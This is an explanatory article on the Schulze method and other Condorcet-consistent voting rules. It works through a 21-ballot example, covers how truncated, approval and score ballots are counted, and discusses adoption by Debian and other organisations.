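# The Schulze method and other Condorcet-consistent voting rules for full and partial ballots

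## Ranked ballots, majority comparisons and cycles

The Schulze method is a voting rule that chooses one winner from ballots on which voters rank the candidates. Markus Schulze proposed it in 1997, and organisations such as the Debian software project use it for internal elections and referendums. It is one of the Condorcet rules, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, whose work on majority decisions appeared in France in 1785. These rules compare the candidates two at a time and elect any candidate who wins every comparison. Sometimes nobody does, because majorities can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The rules differ in how they then pick a winner. The Schulze method compares chains of majorities and rates each chain by its weakest majority.

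### An election with 21 ballots

The first worked example in Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, has 21 voters and four candidates: a, b, c and d. With each ranking written from best to worst, the ballots are:

| Number of ballots | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 8 | acdb |
| 2 | badc |
| 4 | cdba |
| 4 | dbac |
| 3 | dcba |

Eight voters, then, put a first, c second, d third and b last. The full collection of 21 ballots is the profile.

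Schulze defines a profile as a list of weak orders, one for each ballot. A weak order is a ranking that allows ties. It sorts the candidates into levels, so a voter who ranks a above b and b above c also ranks a above c, and a voter who ties a with b and b with c also ties a with c. None of the 21 voters here used a tie, but their rankings are still weak orders, with one candidate on each level.

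The count starts from pairs. N[a,b] stands for the number of ballots that put a strictly above b. Only the eight acdb voters put a above b, so N[a,b] is 8. The other 13 voters put b above a, so N[b,a] is 13 and b beats a. Four candidates make six pairs:

| Pair | First above second | Second above first | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 8 | 2 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 13 | b |
| a and c | 8 + 2 + 4 = 14 | 4 + 3 = 7 | a |
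| a and d | 8 + 2 = 10 | 4 + 4 + 3 = 11 | d |
| b and c | 2 + 4 = 6 | 8 + 4 + 3 = 15 | c |
| b and d | 2 | 8 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 19 | d |
| c and d | 8 + 4 = 12 | 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 | c |

### Majorities in a circle

A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate in these one-to-one comparisons. This election has none, because a loses to b and d, b loses to c and d, c loses to a, and d loses to c.

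Instead, it has a majority cycle, in which a beats c by 14 to 7, c beats d by 12 to 9, and d beats a by 11 to 10. The majorities can form a cycle even though no single ballot does, because a different group of voters makes up each majority. The acdb voters support a over c and c over d, but oppose d over a. The cdba voters support c over d and d over a, but oppose a over c. The dbac voters support d over a and a over c, but oppose c over d.

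The same table contains a cycle of a, c and b, and a longer one through all four candidates, in which a beats c, c beats d, d beats b and b beats a. There must be a cycle whenever every candidate loses to somebody. In that case we can start from any candidate and keep moving to one who beats the current candidate, and because the number of candidates is finite, we eventually return to one we have already visited.

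If a had not stood and the voters had kept the rest of their rankings, c would beat b by 15 to 6 and d by 12 to 9, and would be the Condorcet winner. If c had stayed out instead, d would be the Condorcet winner, beating a narrowly and b by 19 to 2. A Condorcet-consistent rule elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, so it must elect c in the election without a, and d in the election without c. With all four candidates present, there is no Condorcet winner, so the requirement does not determine who is elected. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, call these rules "Condorcet extensions". The name fits because each rule extends Condorcet's principle to profiles where the principle gives no answer. The Schulze method is one of these rules, and it elects d on the 21 ballots.

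Many rules for ranked ballots lack this property. Instant-runoff voting, the usual form of "ranked-choice voting" in American elections, eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those ballots to their next choices until someone has a majority. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, describe the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, where the instant runoff elected Bob Kiss even though Andy Montroll would have beaten each of the other candidates one to one.

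The Smith set is the smallest group of candidates whose members each beat everyone outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, that candidate is the set's only member. In the 21-ballot election the set contains all four candidates, because the long cycle runs through all of them and any smaller group would include someone who loses to a candidate outside it. A 2021 city council race in Minneapolis, which Todd and Volić also analyse, has a smaller set. Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. All three beat the other two candidates by more than 2,000 votes, so the Smith set is Arab, Gordon and Worlobah, and one of them should win despite the cycle.

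Scoring rules give points by position on the ballot and elect the candidate with the highest total. They avoid cycles because totals always fall into an order, apart from ties. The best-known example is the Borda count. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (McCune and Wilson, 2026) defines it for m candidates as giving m − 1 points for a first place, m − 2 for a second, and so on down to zero. An acdb ballot therefore gives 3 points to a, 2 to c, 1 to d and none to b. However, a Condorcet winner, when one exists, does not always have the highest total.

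### Why a cycle calls for a rule

Majority rule alone does not settle who should win the 21-ballot election, because for every candidate there is another whom a majority prefers. If a wins, 13 voters prefer b. If b wins, 19 prefer d. If c wins, 14 prefer a, and if d wins, 12 prefer c.

A meeting could try to get round this by voting on one pair at a time and keeping the winner for the next round. That always produces a result, but in a cycle the result depends on the order of the votes. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, point out that cycles can in theory give considerable power to whoever sets that order. With the 21 ballots the power is complete:

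| First vote | Second vote | Last vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| d beats b | c beats d | a beats c | a |
| c beats d | a beats c | b beats a | b |
| b beats a | d beats b | c beats d | c |
| a beats c | b beats a | d beats b | d |

A chair who wanted b to win could arrange it by putting c against d in the first vote, so that d is eliminated. Yet 19 of the 21 voters rank b below d. The chair loses this power under a rule that uses all six comparisons at once, provided the group agrees on the rule before anyone sees the ballots.

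### How often cycles occur

In large public elections cycles are rare. Todd and Volić looked for Condorcet winners in four collections of ranked ballots:

| Collection | Contests | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, mostly public elections | 538 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish local councils | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 0 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 5,884 (26%) |

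The two American cases are the Minneapolis race and a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, in which Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

The online polls come from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free website for ranked polls. The 26% figure overstates the frequency of cycles, because an exact tie between two leading options also leaves a poll without a Condorcet winner, and ties happen easily in small polls. The polls with a Condorcet winner average 33 ballots for 9 options, while the American elections average about 70,000 voters for 5 candidates. Still, clubs and committees are typical users of Condorcet rules, and one choosing among many options probably has more in common with the online polls than with a Scottish council election.

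The frequency of cycles also varies with subject matter. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers sources as varied as Formula 1 seasons, the Tour de France and rankings of cities. It reports a Condorcet winner in 86% of its elections, and in another 8% a candidate who ties with at least one other but loses to none. In the remaining 6% or so, every candidate loses to another, so there is a cycle. The same calculation gives about 35% for the city rankings.

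The broadest evidence on national politics comes from Barbaro and Kurella, who used surveys taken after 253 elections in 59 countries. Respondents had rated parties or presidential candidates on an 11-point scale, and Barbaro and Kurella turned each person's ratings into a ranking, with equal ratings as ties and unrated parties at the bottom. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle that prevented a Condorcet winner. One of the 41 presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011, but it disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. To catch cycles further down the order, they also checked every set of three parties or candidates, and found cycles in five of the 8,099 sets (0.06%).

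The surveys sampled about 1,700 people per election, so a close majority in the survey could have gone the other way in the electorate. To test for this, Barbaro and Kurella redrew each sample at random 10,000 times. In 198 of the parliamentary elections, no redrawn sample produced a cycle. The winner can be uncertain even when there is no cycle. In the German election of 2013, the Christian Democrats beat the Social Democrats by only 799 respondents to 772, and the Social Democrats were the Condorcet winner in about a quarter of the redrawn samples. But the Christian Democrats' lead over the Greens was solid, and every redrawn sample put the parties in a consistent order.

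The likely reason is that political preferences are far from random. Cycles would be impossible if all voters placed the parties on the same left-to-right line and each voter liked parties less the further they lay from that voter's favourite on either side. Real electorates only come near this pattern, but Barbaro and Kurella found that voters seldom rank the middle party of a trio last, and that seems to be enough. The lack of a common line also explains why the city rankings give such different results.

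So in a national election, two Condorcet-consistent rules will almost always elect the same winner, but a rule of another kind may elect someone else. Even under the Borda count, which comes close, only 93.4% of winners in the survey data were also Condorcet winners.

### Where the method came from and who uses it

Condorcet's discovery of the cycle was mostly forgotten for about 150 years, until Duncan Black and Kenneth Arrow revived the subject around 1950. Schulze first circulated his proposal outside the journals, sending it in 1997 to people interested in the mathematics of elections, and it was debated on the Election-Methods mailing list in 1997 and 1998. Schulze describes the method as a slight modification of MinMax, an older rule that elects the candidate whose worst defeat is the weakest.

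Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, was an early adopter of the Schulze method. In December 2000 the developer Raul Miller proposed repairing the voting procedure in the project's constitution, then withdrew the proposal while a committee studied the problem. According to Debian's *RFD*, a call for discussion on the project's mailing list, the committee recommended "Clone proof SSD" (Schwartz sequential dropping), which finds the Schulze winner by discarding weak defeats. Debian's *Constitutional Amendment* (2003) records that developers approved the change that June by 144 votes to 16, well above the required three-to-one majority.

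The Debian project still elects its leader every year from ranked ballots. In April 2026, 347 of 1,039 developers voted (Giraud, 2026, *Debian Project Leader election 2026 is over, Sruthi Chandran elected!*). The previous year's pairwise tally (Debian, 2025) shows a typical result. Andreas Tille beat one option by 261 to 78 and another by 318 to 39, and no option defeated Tille, so there was no cycle to resolve.

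By Schulze's own count, as of October 2026, more than 200 organisations with over 4,000,000 members in total use the method. His list includes the software projects Gentoo, Ubuntu and Kubernetes, several Pirate Parties, the pan-European party Volt, and the Spanish town of Silla, which adopted the method for referendums. Far fewer than four million people cast ballots. Some very large organisations are listed for a narrow use, such as the Association for Computing Machinery, with about 110,000 members, which is included for how it manages conference reviews.

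The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, elected members of its Board of Trustees by the Schulze method in 2008, 2009 and 2011. In 2013 it switched to a ballot on which voters mark each candidate "support", "oppose" or "neutral" (The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper, 2013). Electowiki's *Wikimedia explicit approval elections* lists the same system for 2015 and 2017. By 2024 the foundation had returned to ranked ballots, and it filled four seats that year by the single transferable vote, which eliminates candidates in rounds and transfers their votes to the voters' next preferences (Bri, HaeB and colleagues, *One election's end, another election's beginning*, 2024).

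## What each kind of ballot tells the count

The Schulze method uses ballots only through the pairwise counts. For each pair of candidates, a ballot either puts one above the other, which adds one to that candidate's side of the comparison, or leaves the pair open and adds nothing to either side. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs among m candidates, and ballot designs differ in how many of them a voter can settle. One of the eight acdb voters from the 21-ballot election might submit any of these:

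| Ballot | What the voter marks | Pairs compared | Pairs left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | a, c, d, b in order | all six | none |
| Ranking with ties | a first, c and d level, b last | ab, ac, ad, bc, bd | cd |
| Truncated ballot | a first, then nothing | ab, ac, ad | bc, bd, cd |
| Top-two list | a first, c second | ab, ac, ad, bc, cd | bd |
| Approval ballot | a and c | ab, ad, bc, cd | ac, bd |
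| Scores out of 10 | a 10, c 9, d 2, b 0 | all six | none |

The entries for the truncated ballot and the top-two list are based on the convention that the voter prefers every listed candidate to every unlisted one. This does not always match what the voter meant.

### Rankings with and without ties

If every voter submits a full ranking, every ballot counts in every pair, so N[a,b] and N[b,a] add up to the number of voters. Each number therefore determines the other, and Schulze notes that all sensible measures of a majority's strength, including margins and winning votes, put the majorities in the same order. These measures can disagree only when some voters express no preference between two candidates.

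When a ballot requires a full ranking without ties, a voter who knows only two of eight candidates still has to put the other six in some order, and the count gives those guesses the same weight as firm opinions. Allowing ties lets the voter rank the six equally instead of guessing.

Schulze's formal input is a list of weak orders, which are rankings that allow ties. A voter who has compared only a with c, and prefers a, cannot submit just that comparison, because the ballot must also place b. Ranking b equal to a puts it above c, and ranking b equal to c puts it below a.

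Voters often use ties when the rules allow them. In August 2026 Debian's developers voted on eight proposals about the use of large language models in the project, with "None of the above" as a ninth option. According to Debian's tally (2026), 213 of the 425 voters preferred the proposal to reject such models "as far as practical" over the proposal to ban contributions made with them, 88 preferred the ban, and 124 expressed no preference between the two. Yet for each proposal, at least 401 voters put it either above or below "None of the above". Many developers seem to have taken more care to separate the proposals they could accept from those they could not than to order the proposals within each group. The tally does not show how many of the 124 tied the two proposals deliberately and how many left both blank, because the count treats both kinds of ballot the same way.

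### Truncated ballots

Schulze treats a voter who does not rank everyone as strictly preferring every ranked candidate to every unranked one, and as indifferent among the unranked ones. This is called bottom completion. It puts the unranked candidates together on one level below the ranked ones, which turns a truncated ballot into an ordinary weak order.

Under this rule, leaving out exactly one candidate is the same as ranking that candidate last, so a list of three names out of four is a full ranking. A blank ballot ranks all the candidates equally, so it adds nothing to any pairwise count and cannot change the result.

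Debian wrote the same convention into its voting procedure. Under the draft counting rules in *current A.6 draft* (2002), ranked options are "preferred to all unranked options", and the voter has no preference between unranked options. The instructions in Debian's *General Resolution* (2019), for a vote with eight choices, also let voters skip numbers and give several choices the same number. Skipping numbers makes no difference, so a voter who numbers three choices 1, 2 and 3 casts the same ballot as one who numbers them 1, 5 and 8.

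Political elections in the United States generally let voters leave candidates unranked but not tie the candidates they do rank. Holliday (2025), in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method for Final Four*, models each of these ballots as a "linear order with bottom indifference", meaning a strict ranking followed by a single group of tied candidates. Every such ballot is a weak order, but weak orders also include rankings that these ballots do not allow, such as two favourites tied for first above the rest.

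### Top-k lists

Voters choose how many candidates to rank on a truncated ballot, but on a top-k ballot the organiser requires everyone to rank exactly k favourites. *Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots* (Ayadi, Ben Amor and Lang, 2020) counts comparisons on these ballots as bottom completion does. A listed candidate beats every unlisted candidate and every listed candidate ranked lower, while two unlisted candidates remain incomparable.

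A ballot that ranks k of the m candidates settles the k(k − 1)/2 pairs among the listed candidates and the k(m − k) pairs between a listed and an unlisted candidate. It leaves the (m − k)(m − k − 1)/2 pairs among the unlisted candidates undecided. With four candidates, a top-two list settles five of the six pairs, but with 20 candidates, a top-three list settles only 54 of 190.

The open pairs are also unevenly distributed. Many ballots compare a popular candidate with others, while two candidates whom few voters list may be compared on hardly any ballots. In an election with 20 candidates, the ballots may therefore provide a good deal of information about who should win but very little about who should come fifteenth.

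### Approval ballots

On an approval ballot, the voter marks any number of candidates as acceptable without ranking them, and the usual count elects the candidate with the most marks. As a weak order, the ballot has two levels, approved and not approved. *Approval Voting with Intransitive Preferences* (2017) describes the corresponding voter as someone who prefers every candidate in one group to every candidate in the other and is indifferent within each group.

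When every ballot has this form, the Schulze method gives exactly the approval ranking. To see why, take any two candidates, a and b, and sort the ballots into four piles:

- p ballots with marks for both a and b
- q ballots with a mark for a only
- r ballots with a mark for b only
- s ballots with a mark for neither

Write A(a) for the number of approvals a receives. Then A(a) = p + q and A(b) = p + r. Only the q ballots put a strictly above b, and only the r ballots put b strictly above a, so:

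N[a,b] − N[b,a] = q − r = (p + q) − (p + r) = A(a) − A(b)

The ballots in the first and last piles cancel out, so a beats b exactly when a has more approvals, and the two tie when their approvals are equal. A majority cycle is impossible because each candidate in it would need more approvals than the next, so the first would need more approvals than itself. The economist Ken-ichi Inada observed in 1964 that two-level ballots produce no cycles. Maniquet and Mongin (2014), in *Approval voting and Arrow's impossibility theorem*, derive this in the same way, from the fact that majority voting and approval voting rank the candidates identically on these ballots.

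If one candidate alone has the highest total, that candidate beats everyone else and is the Condorcet winner, so every Condorcet-consistent rule must elect them. To determine the rest of the ranking, the Schulze method compares candidates a and b through paths, which are chains of links from one candidate to the next. It ranks a above b if the strongest path from a to b is stronger than the strongest path from b to a.

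If a has more approvals than b, the direct link from a to b is a victory, and that link is itself a path from a to b. Because b has fewer approvals than a, any path from b to a must include a link from one candidate to another with more approvals. That link is a defeat, and a path is no stronger than its weakest link, so no path from b to a is stronger than a defeat. Schulze proves that every victory is stronger than every tie, and every tie stronger than every defeat, provided that more support or less opposition makes a link stronger and that reversing all the ballots reverses the order of the links. Margins and winning votes both meet these conditions, so the method ranks a above b.

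If a and b have equal totals, the direct link is a tie in both directions. A longer path between them either stays at the same total, so all its links are ties, or includes both a rise and a fall in total, and the rise is a defeat. The strongest path each way is therefore a tie. All ties are equally strong under the same conditions, so the method ranks neither candidate above the other. The Schulze ranking therefore matches the full approval ranking, including any ties.

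The proof still holds when voters approve different numbers of candidates, as long as every ballot has at most two levels. If some voters submit approvals and others full rankings, the pairwise differences need not follow the approval totals, and cycles can occur.

### One name on each ballot

On the simplest ballot, the voter names one candidate. With bottom completion, this is an approval ballot with one approval. The Schulze ranking of such ballots is therefore the plurality ranking, which orders candidates by the number of voters who named them. *Approval Voting with Intransitive Preferences* likewise treats plurality as approval voting with exactly one approval per voter.

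Other Condorcet rules also reduce to plurality when each ballot names only one candidate. Ayadi and colleagues point out that this happens with every rule they examine, three of which are based on pairwise comparisons. A group that runs Condorcet software on single-choice ballots will therefore get the plurality winner, without the benefit of a Condorcet rule.

### The 21 voters with approval ballots

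Suppose each of the 21 voters approves their top two candidates. The eight acdb voters approve a and c, the two badc voters approve b and a, and so on. The totals are 10 for a, 6 for b, 15 for c and 11 for d, so c wins. The pairwise counts agree:

| Pair | First above second | Second above first | Left level | Difference | Difference in approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 8 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
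| a and c | 2 | 7 | 12 | −5 | 10 − 15 = −5 |
| a and d | 10 | 11 | 0 | −1 | 10 − 11 = −1 |
| b and c | 6 | 15 | 0 | −9 | 6 − 15 = −9 |
| b and d | 2 | 7 | 12 | −5 | 6 − 11 = −5 |
| c and d | 8 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 15 − 11 = 4 |

With full rankings, the Schulze method elects d, and a beats c by 14 to 7. With these approval ballots, c beats a by 7 to 2, although no voter's preferences have changed. Eight voters approve both a and c, and the four dbac voters approve neither, so these 12 ballots record no preference between the two. All 12 voters prefer a to c, so the count loses 12 of the 14 votes for a over c and none of the votes for c over a. This reverses the majority and breaks the cycle.

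The result also depends on how many candidates each voter approves:

| Approvals per voter | a | b | c | d | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 7 | a |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 15 | 11 | c |
| 3 | 14 | 13 | 15 | 21 | d |

In each row the Schulze method elects the candidate with the highest total. The method accepts approval ballots, but an organisation that has collected them can just add up the approvals, since calculating the paths doesn't change the winner. Voters did not record which of two approved candidates they preferred, or by how much, and no calculation on the ballots can recover that information.

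Maniquet and Mongin prove that, with three or more candidates and two-level ballots, approval voting is the only rule for building a collective ranking that meets four conditions. The rule must treat all voters alike, rank a above b if every voter does, and rank them level if every voter does. Its order of a and b must also depend only on how voters order those two, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, when voters may submit any ranking, no rule can satisfy both this last condition and unanimity unless a single voter dictates the outcome. Arrow's result does not apply to two-level ballots because they contain so little information.

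A rule that gives up the last condition can also use the number of candidates each voter approved. Maniquet and Mongin mention equal cumulative voting, in which each voter has one vote and splits it evenly among the candidates they approve. An approval is then worth a full vote if it is the voter's only one, but a third of a vote if it is one of three. This weighting is debatable, because a voter may approve only one candidate out of enthusiasm or because they have not heard of the others.

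### Scores

On a score ballot, the voter gives each candidate a number, such as 0 to 10. The ballot ranks one candidate above another wherever their scores differ and expresses no preference between candidates with equal scores. The Schulze method uses only the resulting order. In Schulze's words, "only the cast order of the preferences matters, not the absolute numbers". A voter who gives a 10, c 9, d 2 and b 0 has the same effect as one who gives a 10, c 3, d 2 and b 1, since both ballots give the order acdb.

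Counting only which candidate each voter prefers in a pair discards the strength of that preference, which can change the winner. Suppose two voters give *a* 6 points and *b* 5, while a third gives *a* 0 and *b* 10. Adding the scores elects *b* by 20 to 12, but counting pairs elects *a* by 2 to 1. The total reflects the third voter's stronger preference, which is the main argument for adding scores.

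One objection to totals is that they treat one voter's points as equal to another's, although voters do not share a common scale. Some rarely go above 7, and others use only the top and bottom scores. Totals also reward exaggeration. If the first two voters give a 10 points and b none, a wins by 20 to 10, even though their order of preference has not changed. The pairwise count is 2 to 1 in both cases. Rankings give less information than scores, but they mean the same thing on every ballot.

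Scores can also become approvals instead of rankings. *Approval voting without ballot restrictions* studies "endorsement rules", which convert ballots of any form into sets of endorsed candidates and elect the candidate with the most endorsements. Unlike converting scores into a ranking, converting them into approvals requires someone to choose a cut-off, and a cut-off of 5 may produce a different winner from a cut-off of 7.

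To let a voter rank every candidate without ties, a rating scale needs at least as many values as there are candidates. On a scale from 1 to 5, a voter with nine candidates must tie some of them, and a scale with two values is an approval ballot. When Barbaro and Kurella turned survey ratings into rankings, they put unrated parties at the bottom, but a respondent may skip a party because they dislike it or because they know nothing about it.

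### What an unlisted candidate means

A voter may leave a candidate unranked because they dislike the candidate, know too little to judge, or were never shown the candidate. In all three cases, bottom completion places the candidate below every candidate the voter ranked.

The rule that blank options count as ranked below every marked option best suits voters who leave options blank because they dislike them. Debian's 2019 instructions tell voters that they may rank "Further Discussion", the option of rejecting every proposal for now, and leave unacceptable choices blank. A blank then counts as a vote against a proposal because it places the proposal below "Further Discussion". This works only if the voter ranks "Further Discussion" itself. In *Re: What does FD Mean* (2021), a thread on Debian's mailing list, a developer gave the example of a ballot with six options, the last of which is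 "Further Discussion". A voter who marks the first option 1, "Further Discussion" 2 and nothing else rejects the other four. A voter who marks only the first option leaves those four level with "Further Discussion", and so casts no vote on whether they are acceptable. Both ballots are valid, but the developer thought voters more likely to intend the first, and recommended ranking every option.

A voter with no opinion of a candidate has no reason to vote against them, so the Condorcet Internet Voting Service (CIVS) offers "no opinion" as a separate answer, which gives no information about how that choice compares with the others. CIVS warns in its help pages that voters often pick this answer when they dislike a choice or know nothing about it, and suggests a low rank instead in many such cases. It reserves "no opinion" mainly for voters who are not supposed to judge a particular choice.

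The two conventions treat what looks like the same ballot differently. A voter who marks one candidate 1 and leaves the rest blank in a Debian election ranks that candidate above all the others, while a CIVS voter who ranks one choice first and answers "no opinion" for the rest expresses no preference at all. Experienced voters have confused the two. In 2002 a contributor to the thread *Call for votes for the debian project leader election 2002* told Debian's voters that a blank meant their vote did not count against that option, so naming one person and leaving the rest blank "pretty much means nothing". But Srivastava confirmed in the same thread that the counting scripts put unmarked choices together below the marked ones.

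The question came up again in 2018 at Software in the Public Interest, a non-profit that supports free software projects. A member asked whether leaving a candidate off a ballot in the board election meant "least preference or no preference". Jackson answered that it meant least preference, which differed from the organisation's past practice and was worth pointing out to voters. A voter who had learned the old convention could have ranked a candidate last without knowing it.

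Candidates whom the voter had no chance to rank are the hardest case. In Ayadi and colleagues' interpretation of top-k ballots, voters may well have a complete order in mind, but the organiser asks only for their top k candidates. The unlisted candidates are then tied at the bottom because the organiser does not know how the voter ranks them, not because the voter is indifferent. The voter still prefers the listed candidates to the unlisted ones, as long as the voter chose the list from all the candidates.

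Write-in candidates lack even that safeguard. Schulze's proposed election rules allow voters to add names to the ballot, and apply bottom completion to any candidate a voter leaves unranked. Suppose five voters in the 21-ballot election write in a fifth candidate, e, at the top, and the other 16 rank the four printed candidates without having seen e's name. Under bottom completion, e loses to each of the others by 16 to 5. If the count used only the ballots that list e, e would beat each of them by 5 to 0 and be the Condorcet winner. In an election to office, the 16 to 5 result is easier to defend, since otherwise five supporters could elect someone unknown to everybody else. But it is not evidence that 16 people considered e and preferred the other four.

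## Calculating the Schulze winner and ranking

The Schulze method uses the pairwise counts to rank candidates through both direct and indirect comparisons. It treats the comparison of candidate a with candidate b as a link from a to b, with support N[a,b] and opposition N[b,a]. The 21 ballots are all full rankings, so support alone can serve as the strength of a link. With ties or truncated ballots, there is more than one way to measure strength, but the method needs only an order of the links from strongest to weakest.

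### Paths and their strength

A path from a to b is a list of candidates that starts with a, ends with b and names nobody twice. Each candidate on the list has a link to the next, and the strength of the path is the strength of its weakest link. P[a,b] is the strength of the strongest path from a to b. It is never less than the strength of the direct link from a to b, because that link is also a path.

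Candidate a ranks above candidate b when P[a,b] is greater than P[b,a]. A candidate wins if nobody ranks above them.

The weakest link matters because it limits how few voters a ranking can overrule. Suppose a path from a to b has strength 14. A ranking that agrees with every link on the path puts a above b, so any ranking with b above a must contradict at least one link, and at least 14 voters support each link. In general, a ranking with b above a overrules at least P[a,b] voters on some pair, and a ranking with a above b overrules at least P[b,a] voters on some pair. The method chooses the order with the lower minimum.

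Each link on a path from a to b can have different supporters, and sometimes few voters agree with all of the links, so the strength of the path is not the number of voters who prefer a to b.

Computer scientists call the strongest path the widest path or the bottleneck path. Finding such a path is also a problem in network routing, where the connection with the lowest capacity limits how fast data can move along the whole route.

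### The 21 ballots by hand

The six majorities in the 21-ballot election, from strongest to weakest, are d over b (19), c over b (15), a over c (14), b over a (13), c over d (12) and d over a (11). The reverse links have at most 10 supporters each. Chains of majorities connect every candidate to every other, so the six majorities are enough to find all the strongest paths.

For three of the pairs, the competing paths are:

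| From and to | Path | Support for each link | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| a to b | a, c, b | 14, 15 | 14 |
| a to b | a, c, d, b | 14, 12, 19 | 12 |
| b to a | b, a | 13 | 13 |
| a to d | a, c, d | 14, 12 | 12 |
| d to a | d, a | 11 | 11 |
| d to a | d, b, a | 19, 13 | 13 |
| c to d | c, d | 12 | 12 |
| d to c | d, a, c | 11, 14 | 11 |
| d to c | d, b, a, c | 19, 13, 14 | 13 |

The best path from a to b has strength 14 and the best path back has strength 13, so a ranks above b. In the same way d ranks above a, by 13 to 12, and above c, also by 13 to 12. The strongest paths for all the pairs are:

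| | to a | to b | to c | to d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from a | – | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| from b | 13 | – | 13 | 12 |
| from c | 13 | 15 | – | 12 |
| from d | 13 | 19 | 13 | – |

To rank two candidates, we compare the two entries that mirror each other across the diagonal. Candidate a ranks above c by 14 to 13, c ranks above b by 15 to 13, and d ranks above b by 19 to 12. The full ranking is d, a, c, b, so d wins.

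This ranking goes against two majorities, the 13 voters who prefer b to a and the 12 who prefer c to d. The majorities among a, c and b form a cycle, since 14 voters prefer a to c, 15 prefer c to b and 13 prefer b to a. Any ranking has to go against at least one of these three majorities, and this one goes against only the smallest. It places a above b even though only eight of the 21 voters prefer a to b. Those eight, who all voted acdb, are also the only voters who agree with both links on the path from a through c to b.

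### A procedure for any number of candidates

Listing paths by hand soon becomes impractical, because their number grows very quickly with the number of candidates. Schulze uses the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, a textbook method from 1962 for finding shortest paths. For strongest paths, it takes the weakest link where the original adds up distances, and looks for the largest result instead of the smallest:

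```
for each ordered pair of candidates j, k:
    P[j,k] = strength of the link from j to k

for each candidate i:
    for each candidate j other than i:
        for each candidate k other than i and j:
            detour = the weaker of P[j,i] and P[i,k]
            if detour is stronger than P[j,k]:
                P[j,k] = detour

for each ordered pair of candidates j, k:
    if P[j,k] is stronger than P[k,j]:
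        rank j above k
```

The middle part asks, for each candidate i in turn, whether going through i improves the best path found so far between any two others. With four candidates it makes 24 comparisons. On the 21 ballots, nine of them lead to a change:

| Candidate i | Changes |
|---|---|
| a | b to c rises from 6 to 13, b to d from 2 to 10, d to c from 9 to 11 |
| b | c to a rises from 7 to 13, d to a from 11 to 13, d to c from 11 to 13 |
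| c | a to b rises from 8 to 14, a to d from 10 to 12, b to d from 10 to 12 |
| d | none |

A program that also records the last stop before k on each improved path can list the paths themselves at the end.

The outer loop has to run over the intermediate candidate i. After the loop has processed some candidates, each P[j,k] is the strength of the strongest path from j to k that passes only through those candidates. When the next i is added, the strongest path either avoids i, in which case P[j,k] is already correct, or passes through i once. In the second case, the path splits into a part from j to i and a part from i to k. Both parts pass only through candidates already processed, so P[j,i] and P[i,k] hold their strengths. After the loop has processed every candidate, P[j,k] is the strength of the strongest path from j to k through any candidates.

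If i is in the inner loop instead, the program finishes with each pair before it has found the paths that the pair depends on. For the 21 ballots, with the candidates listed in the order d, c, b, a, the program starts with the path from d to c. It finds the detour through a, with strength 11, but misses the path through b and a because it has not yet computed the path from b to c through a. It never returns to this pair, so P[d,c] stays at 11 instead of 13. The output then has c above d by 12 to 11, d above a by 13 to 12, and a above c by 14 to 13. Nobody wins, because these three form a cycle and b is below all of them.

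The same faulty program happens to give the right answer when the candidates are in alphabetical order, so a test on one small election can miss the mistake. In his paper, Schulze emphatically warns programmers about the order of the loops.

### Why there is always a winner

Unlike majorities, the path comparisons cannot form a cycle. Schulze proves that they are transitive: if a ranks above b and b ranks above c, then a ranks above c.

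The proof relies on one fact about any three candidates:

P[a,c] ≥ the smaller of P[a,b] and P[b,c]

We can show this by joining the strongest path from a to b with the strongest path from b to c. If the combined route visits a candidate twice, we cut out the part between the two visits. This only removes links, so the remaining path from a to c is at least as strong as the weaker of the two original paths.

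Now suppose that P[a,b] > P[b,a] and P[b,c] > P[c,b]. There are two cases.

If P[a,b] ≥ P[b,c], the fact above gives P[a,c] ≥ P[b,c]. The same fact for a route from c through a to b says that P[c,b] is at least the smaller of P[c,a] and P[a,b]. But P[a,b] ≥ P[b,c] > P[c,b], so P[a,b] is too large to be that smaller value. It must be P[c,a], and so P[c,a] ≤ P[c,b]. Together:

P[c,a] ≤ P[c,b] < P[b,c] ≤ P[a,c]

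If P[a,b] < P[b,c], the fact gives P[a,c] ≥ P[a,b]. For a route from b through c to a, it says that P[b,a] is at least the smaller of P[b,c] and P[c,a]. Since P[b,c] > P[a,b] > P[b,a], the smaller value must be P[c,a], and so P[c,a] ≤ P[b,a]. Together:

P[c,a] ≤ P[b,a] < P[a,b] ≤ P[a,c]

In both cases P[a,c] > P[c,a], so a ranks above c.

There is therefore always at least one winner. If every candidate had another ranked above them, the ranking would contain a cycle. Majority preferences can contain cycles, but this ranking is transitive, so a candidate in the cycle would rank above themselves, which is impossible. Moving up the ranking from any losing candidate therefore leads to a winner, who ranks above that candidate. This means a sole winner ranks above all the other candidates.

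### Checking a result without repeating the count

Once someone has calculated the result, others can check it with much less work. Schulze shows that two pieces of evidence are enough to prove that a ranks above b. The first is a path from a to b in which every link has strength at least s, for some value s. The second is a division of the candidates into two groups, with b in the first and a in the second, such that every link from the first group to the second is weaker than s. Any path from b to a must cross from the first group to the second, so it must include a link weaker than s.

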